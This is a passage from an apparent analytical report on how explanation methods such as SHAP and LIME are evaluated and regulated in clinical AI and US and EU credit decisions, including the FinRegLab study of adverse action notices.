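**Robustness** covers only studies that combine several explanations, for example by voting or a weighted sum. These studies should report which methods they used and how they combined them. This information is useful, but it doesn't test robustness, since a combination can do worse than its best member, as the plain average did in Decker and colleagues' experiment.

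None of the 14 items specifically calls for a deletion test, an infidelity score or a check with randomised weights. Researchers could therefore complete the checklist without testing whether their explanations depend on what the model has learned. Adding these tests under correctness would fill the most important gap.

Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional. They planned to register it with the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, and refine it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer rounds of questions until they approach consensus. In August 2026, Barki and colleagues still described the checklist as a first step that needed testing in clinical settings. They also wrote that no validated instrument covered both the technical fidelity and the clinical relevance of explanations. They cite the checklist but do not apply it to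 a system, so their paper provides no evidence that it works in practice.

### Clinical coherence and faithfulness

The checklist's reasonableness item, called coherence in its text, favors explanations that match medical knowledge and clinicians' reasoning. Brankovic and colleagues say such explanations increase trust. The danger is that an explanation can increase trust by concealing how the model works.

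Patients who have been in hospital for a long time are more likely to deteriorate, but a doctor cannot act on this. Brankovic and colleagues therefore recommend showing clinicians only highly relevant, actionable variables, with others such as length of stay as optional context at most. Yet their item on bias lists length of stay, along with age, race and gender, as a variable whose unusually high importance could reveal a biased model. If length of stay drove a prediction and the screen showed only breathing rate and blood pressure, the doctor would see a coherent explanation that left out the main reason.

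An explanation that conflicts with medical knowledge can be more informative than one that agrees with it. Alalawi generated changes to a patient's blood tests that would make a model predict "healthy" instead of cirrhosis. In one result, the largest changes were increases in albumin and bilirubin. More albumin makes sense, because a failing liver produces less of it. But high bilirubin is normally a sign of liver disease, so a specialist would probably give this explanation a low rating. Running the model on the altered record would show whether the changes do make it predict "healthy". If they do, either the model treats high bilirubin as a sign of health or the method that generated the changes raised bilirubin unnecessarily. Running the model again with only albumin raised would help to distinguish between these possibilities. If the model does treat high bilirubin as a sign of health,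 that would be a good reason not to use it.

Clinicians' ratings are still necessary, because a faithful explanation that nobody can understand or use will not help a patient. They become a problem when developers use them to choose between conflicting explanations. Developers should test faithfulness first and discard explanations that fail. If a faithful explanation gets a low coherence rating, they should investigate the model before looking for an explanation that clinicians find more coherent. They can reasonably use coherence ratings to decide how to present the result, such as whether to group related measurements or use clinical terms.

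Brankovic and colleagues recognise some of these tensions. They note that an explanation can be actionable without being causally valid, and that the clinical items may not matter if the only purpose is to find faults in a model. Their first item, purpose, could therefore determine how much weight the others get. For example, a developer looking for faults needs to see length of stay even if a clinician cannot act on it.

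### Reporting guidelines and device regulation

Medical journals have guidelines for AI studies. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers clinical prediction models based on regression or machine learning, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging. Brankovic and colleagues argue that both fall short on explanations, especially on how researchers should evaluate them and how clinicians should use them. A paper could therefore follow a general guideline closely and still present a SHAP chart without reporting its baseline or any test of faithfulness. CLIX-M would fill part of this gap, but it does not list the baseline or value function by name, so authors would also need something like Sarpong and Commey's attribution checklist.

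Regulators' stated aims are broader still. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that the US Food and Drug Administration's action plan for AI-based medical software and the EU's data protection regulation both emphasise transparency, documentation and human oversight. Like the general standards discussed earlier, these aims do not specify what to do when SHAP and LIME conflict. A manufacturer would still have to check the current detailed device rules before seeking approval.

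Such general language makes it easy to claim compliance. Kishore and Navaneethan write that their diabetes model satisfies governance requirements under the EU's AI Act because it has readable weights for its three component models. Those weights show how much the system relies on each component, but not which facts about a patient led to a prediction. The paper also gives two different sets of weights, with one boosted-tree component at 42% of the total in a table and 81% in the discussion.

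## Conflicting explanations and reporting norms in finance

When a US lender refuses an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require it to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. If the lender uses SHAP or LIME to identify those reasons, the notice can list different reasons depending on which method it chose.

### From a score to a notice

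Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe how lenders produce these notices. The process has roughly five steps:

1. The model estimates the applicant's probability of default, and the lender rejects her if it is above a cut-off.
2. An explanation method gives each feature an attribution relative to a baseline, such as the average for approved applicants.
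3. The lender ranks the features that raised her predicted risk.
4. It maps the top features to reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "Length of employment".
5. It lists the principal reasons in the notice, including any that come from rules outside the model, such as a policy of refusing anyone with a bankruptcy on record.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, discourages lenders from giving more than four reasons, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is a key factor. It does not prescribe a method for finding the reasons, and lenders do not have to say whether a value was too high or too low. In the earlier credit-account model, the score rises with the number of accounts up to 15 and then falls. If an applicant with 20 accounts received a notice that gave "number of accounts" as a reason, she would not know from the notice whether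 to close some or open more.

The choice of explanation method can change the notice the applicant receives at step 2. In the loan example with five features, explanation A would give prior default, credit utilisation and loan amount as the reasons. Explanation B would leave out the default and give credit utilisation, loan amount and account age.

The reasons given for a denial also depend on the ranking rule at step 3. Some tools rank features by the size of their attributions and ignore the sign. Under explanation A, such a tool would list income as the third reason for the denial, even though income counted in the applicant's favour.

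Changing the baseline can change the reasons given for a rejection, even when the method and the model stay the same. According to Blattner and colleagues, the official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare a rejected applicant with the average of all applicants, or with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant using a simple scorecard that adds up points for six features. The table shows how many points she lost on each feature under the two comparisons.

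| Feature | Points lost against all applicants | Points lost against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 25 |
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 10 |
| Number of accounts with balances | 12 | 6 |
| Income | 8 | 14 |
| Recent inquiries | 5 | 12 |

A notice based on all applicants would list late payments, utilisation, credit history and accounts with balances. One based on people who just passed would list late payments, income, inquiries and credit history. The notices share only late payments and credit history, yet the lender could defend either. The commentary also permits other methods if their results are substantially similar, but in this example the results of the two approved comparisons would not be substantially similar to each other.

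Grouping features at step 4 can change the reasons again. Suppose a model has separate features for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and each adds three percentage points to an applicant's risk. If four other features add between four and six points each, late payments will not appear in a notice with four reasons. If the lender first adds the three late-payment contributions together, late payments become the main reason, with nine points.

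### The withdrawn federal guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules for many lenders, issued two statements on denials by complex models. Blattner and colleagues report that in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of any method they use to explain credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB did not say how to do so. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons do not accurately or specifically describe the decision.

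The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports that they were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day, and it advises lawyers on how to keep using them in consumer cases.

After the withdrawal, lenders must still give applicants their principal reasons, because the statutes and Regulation B require it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, concern other matters. The most important change removes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its effects. However, these circulars' guidance on checking a post-hoc explanation is no longer in force.

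However, in the trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) writes that the bureau issued a Circular 2026-03 on complex algorithms on 5 May 2026. The description closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the number and date may be mistakes. A lender should look for the document on the CFPB's website before relying on it.

### The FinRegLab study

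Blattner and colleagues carried out the most detailed public test of explanation tools for adverse action notices. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the study with researchers at Stanford. Its funders included the lender JPMorgan Chase.

The data came from one of the three national US credit bureaus. The researchers selected about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and used half to train the models and half to test them. The models predicted whether a new cardholder would default within 24 months. About 15% of those with known outcomes did. Each credit record had 652 features, such as balances, late payments and recent inquiries.

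The researchers built four models. AUC, the table's measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Simple neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Complex neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

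Seven companies that sell explanation tools joined the study: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Four of them also supplied models of their own. For the main test, the researchers chose 3,000 applicants to whom XGBoost gave more than a 10% risk of default, and treated them as rejected. Five companies named the four features that contributed most to each rejection. The researchers did the same with four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, which made nine tools in total:

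- Four used SHAP and chose the features that raised the risk most.
- Two used SHAP and chose the largest attributions regardless of sign.
- Three used LIME, two of them ignoring the sign.

### Whether the tools named relevant features

Nobody knew the correct reasons, so Blattner and colleagues tested fidelity in two indirect ways. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. If the model often accepted such neighbours, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far her predicted risk fell.

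The table gives average results. "Complex models" means XGBoost and the larger neural network, and "SHAP, positive values" means the four tools that selected the features raising the risk most.

| Model and tool | Neighbours accepted | Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | Applicants moved below the 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: SHAP, positive values | 4% | −4 | 13% |
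| Complex models: LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models: random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression: SHAP, positive values | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression: LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression: random features | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP with positive values clearly did best. LIME did little better than picking features at random, and changing its chosen features in the applicant's favour slightly raised her predicted risk on average. The four SHAP tools also always beat a stricter comparison, in which the researchers changed the features most closely correlated with the ones each tool chose, while LIME beat it 56% of the time.

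The gap between SHAP and LIME comes partly from tools that ignored whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. Two of the three LIME tools did this, so they could list features that had helped the applicant. The two SHAP tools that did so also performed worse than the other four on the complex models. A lender that uses LIME could therefore improve its notices by ranking only the features that raised the risk.

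For the logistic regression, SHAP with positive values did better in the neighbour test, but LIME did better in the perturbation test. The averages cover only a few tools with very different results, but they show that a lender could choose either method and cite a fidelity test to support the choice.

The perturbation test is closer to a test of faithfulness because it changes the model's inputs. A feature can pass the neighbour test even if the model doesn't use it. For example, if rent closely follows income and the model uses only income, people with similar rents will tend to get similar decisions. But the perturbation test leaves related features unchanged, so it may understate the importance of a group of related features, such as those about late payments.

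Even the best tools identified features that had only modest effects on the complex models' predictions. Blattner and colleagues calculate that predicted risk fell by an average of about 17% of the standard deviation of the predictions among the 3,000 applicants. When a model has hundreds of features, there may be no four reasons that account for most of a rejection.

### Whether the tools agreed on the reasons

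The study then counted how many of the four named features two tools shared for the same applicant and model. The average across all pairs of tools was 1.76 for the logistic regression and 0.74 for the complex models, so on a complex model, two tools chosen at random would typically share at most one of four reasons.

Lenders usually group features before they write a notice, so the researchers also sorted the features into categories and counted matches again. One version used 14 types of information, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency. Another used four types of loan product, and a third combined the two into 56 categories. The last row of the table shows roughly how many matches two random lists would have if every feature or category were equally common.

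| Tools compared | Logistic regression, single features | Complex models, single features | Complex models, 56 categories | Complex models, 14 categories | Complex models, 4 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, positive values | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| All SHAP tools | 2.40 | 1.29 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.77 |
| LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |
| Random lists | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

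The first row compares four versions of the same general method, yet on the complex models they agreed on fewer than half of the reasons. One version considered only features with a continuous scale and a consistent direction of effect, which probably lowered the overlap. But the result still means that a lender cannot fully describe its method by saying it uses SHAP.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping and correlations resolve most of the disagreement between high-fidelity tools on complex models, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Sorting features into 14 categories raised the average from 1.79 matches to 2.25, which removed only about a fifth of the mismatches. Sorting them into four product categories removed more than half, but with so few categories, chance alone would produce about two matches. An applicant would also learn very little from a notice that gave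 "credit card" as a reason.

When two of the SHAP tools with positive values named different features in the same position, the features often carried related information, which makes the disagreement somewhat less serious. The average correlation between features in the same position was 0.45 for these tools on the complex models, compared with 0.17 for random pairs and 0.13 for the LIME tools. Even with a correlation of 0.45, two notices could still lead an applicant to check different parts of her credit record.

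Changing the model changed the reasons even more. With positive SHAP values, XGBoost and the complex neural network shared 30% of their reasons for the same applicant, or 1.2 out of four. The logistic regression shared 25% with XGBoost and 16% with the complex network. These differences may be legitimate, because each notice should describe the model that made the decision.

Retraining the same kind of model can also change the top reason for an applicant's result, as it did in Caraker and colleagues' 2026 loan simulation. How often this happens depends on the lender's data, and a lender can measure it by retraining its own model.

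The FinRegLab study does not show how often two tools would produce different finished notices. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so the companies could not translate their results into reason codes. The applications were also more than a decade old when the updated results appeared, and the models were less refined than those lenders normally use.

### Reasons for a denial and routes to approval

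Applicants may read a notice as advice, although the law does not require it to be useful for that purpose. Blattner and colleagues therefore also asked the companies to find changes that would get each rejected applicant approved within a year. They asked for four changes if possible but allowed more. The last column of the table shows the share of suggested changes that were larger than any in the historical data.

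| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants who would be approved | Changes outside the historical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

For XGBoost, the most successful tool got 98% of the applicants approved but suggested changing an average of 235 features. The least successful suggested changing four and got 7% approved. Many of these features measure the same behaviour, so one action by the applicant could change several. Even so, correcting the four items in a notice would rarely have been enough.

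The changes a company suggested also differed from its reasons for the denial. For about a third of the applicants, the two lists had no features in common. The changes suggested by two different companies conflicted even more, with no features in common for 62% of applicants under the logistic regression and 88% under XGBoost. These figures may overstate the conflict, because the researchers did not check whether the different features were closely related.

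More specific reasons would not always help applicants. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy summary of the same project, gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments are a worse sign when the mortgage is large. If a notice accurately described this combination, the applicant might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

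### What lenders and vendors say

Lenders and vendors have a commercial interest in which explanations count as adequate. Stratyfy, one of the seven companies, wrote in a description for the study that its products provide "the level of understanding and control that regulated institutions require". Readers cannot check this claim against the results, because Blattner and colleagues hid which company produced which scores.

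Lenders told the researchers that they combine analysis with judgement when they turn model features into reasons. Broad reason codes are often easier for applicants to understand than technical feature names, which is a good reason to use them. They also help lenders keep details of their models from competitors, but that benefit could lead a lender to choose a vague code when a specific one would help the applicant find a mistake in her record.

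Liput, who runs a company that sells risk-management tools, advises lenders to document how they translate model outputs into reasons, so that fair-lending reviewers can check the reasoning independently. A vendor benefits when lenders think they need more checks, but the advice is sound because the record would let a reviewer find out whether a disputed reason came from the model, the baseline or the mapping.

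### What financial supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors are concerned less with individual notices than with whether a bank understands and controls its models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed supervisors' rules in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The paper, which gives the authors' own views, lists five weaknesses of current explanation methods. Explanations may be inaccurate, change sharply after small changes in the data, fail to generalise, or look plausible while being misleading. The fifth weakness is the lack of universally accepted metrics for checking whether explanations are correct or complete.

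The table summarises some of the documents they reviewed.

| Authority | Document | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Guidance, 2011 | Staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the results make no sense |
| OCC | Handbook, 2021 | Banks should decide whether a model is explainable enough for its use |
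| United Arab Emirates central bank | Standards, 2022 | A bought-in model that a bank does not fully understand is unfit for use |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | Principles, 2023 | Banks should understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to users |
| Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Draft guideline E-23, 2023 | Validation should ensure that relevant people can understand the model |
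| International Association of Insurance Supervisors | Application paper, 2025 | Insurers should explain outcomes meaningfully and recognise the limits of tools such as SHAP and LIME |

As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, none of these requirements includes a measured property of an explanation, such as a minimum fidelity score or a maximum change between repeat runs. A bank could satisfy the wording with a SHAP chart, and a supervisor would have no agreed basis for rejecting it if LIME gave the opposite sign. The withdrawn CFPB circular came closer in calling for lenders to validate the accuracy of the explanation method, but it set no threshold either. The two American documents in the table date from 2011 and 2021, so a US bank has to check for later guidance.

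Some of the requirements are hard to meet. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. Under the Emirati standard, many of those models might be unfit for use. Japan's principles are more lenient and accept that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available.

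Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose several changes. Supervisors could require inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or a set of explanation methods for models that are not inherently explainable. Banks could set explainability standards for each use, with stricter ones where a decision affects customers or large sums of money. Banks would also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one.

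The suite of methods is meant to serve people with different needs, such as customers and auditors. It could also expose conflicts between explanations, but the paper does not say what a bank should do when two of them disagree. Without a rule, the bank could show the customer whichever explanation it preferred.

A more controversial proposal would let banks use some models that fall short of the explainability standard if those models perform much better than simpler ones. In return, banks would accept safeguards such as human oversight, mechanisms that stop a failing model automatically, and frequent stability tests. These tests would check whether the model's outputs remain consistent, but not whether its explanations do, and explanations can change between runs even when the prediction does not.

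Among the FinRegLab models, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, a substantial difference for a lender. But XGBoost used 652 features and the logistic regression used 44, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information. Before granting an exception, a supervisor could ask the bank to compare its complex model with an interpretable one given the same data.

Supervisors could also ask banks to measure a specific property of their explanation tools without waiting for a perfect metric. The FinRegLab tests compare a tool with random and closely correlated features, so they don't require a known correct answer. Supervisors could require a bank to show that its tool beats both on the bank's own model. Such a rule would have excluded some of the tools in the study, but it would not have resolved conflicts between those that passed.

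### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law gives rejected applicants a broader right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the argument to two 2017 papers, one by Goodman and Flaxman, who thought it did, and one by Wachter and colleagues, who disagreed.

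On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled what companies must explain about automated credit decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case described in *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation is not enough.

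A company that calls the information a trade secret has to submit it to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An earlier ruling, in December 2023, established that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

The ruling does not name an explanation method, but its wording fits some methods better than others. Conditional Shapley values, for instance, can give credit to an applicant's rent even when the model ignores it. Telling the applicant that her rent contributed to the decision would misdescribe how the company used her data. Marginal Shapley values would avoid this error. The ruling does not specify which baseline to use, so two companies could comply with it and still give the same applicant different main reasons.

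The court also suggested that a company could tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which is easy to understand and which the company can check by running the model again. But many changes may reverse the same decision, and the companies in the FinRegLab study usually suggested entirely different changes from one another. A true counterfactual therefore may not be the most useful one for the applicant.

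Two newer laws add to the GDPR:

| Provision | When it covers a credit decision | What the applicant can have explained | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is based solely on automated processing and has significant effects | The logic involved and the consequences | Already applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involves automated processing | The logic, the risks and the effect on the decision | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
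| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision uses the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring | The system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" | 2 December 2027 in practice |

The AI Act's date comes from a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the amendment postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems, and the right to an explanation depends on those duties in practice. The Consumer Credit Directive therefore matters more to borrowers for now. It also covers final decisions that an employee makes with the help of a score, which may fall outside the GDPR provision, and it gives borrowers the right to request human intervention and a review of the decision.

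None of the three provisions, as SmarterArticles describes them, sets a test of faithfulness or stability. The essay argues that companies may therefore satisfy the law with explanations that are almost useless to the people who receive them, and it cites three papers from 2026. A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber finds that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". This appears to be the argument of *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example and argues for "justifiable" AI instead. In the third paper, three researchers in Germany conclude that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

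That conclusion is right about the model's judgement, because even a faithful attribution shows only what moved the score. If a lender's model penalises people for changing jobs, the attribution can reveal the penalty but not whether people who change jobs default more often. To challenge the penalty, an applicant would need evidence about how well changing jobs predicts default. But a faithful explanation can still reveal a wrong decision caused by wrong data. If it lists a payment as missed when she made it on time, she can have the record corrected and ask the lender to score her again.
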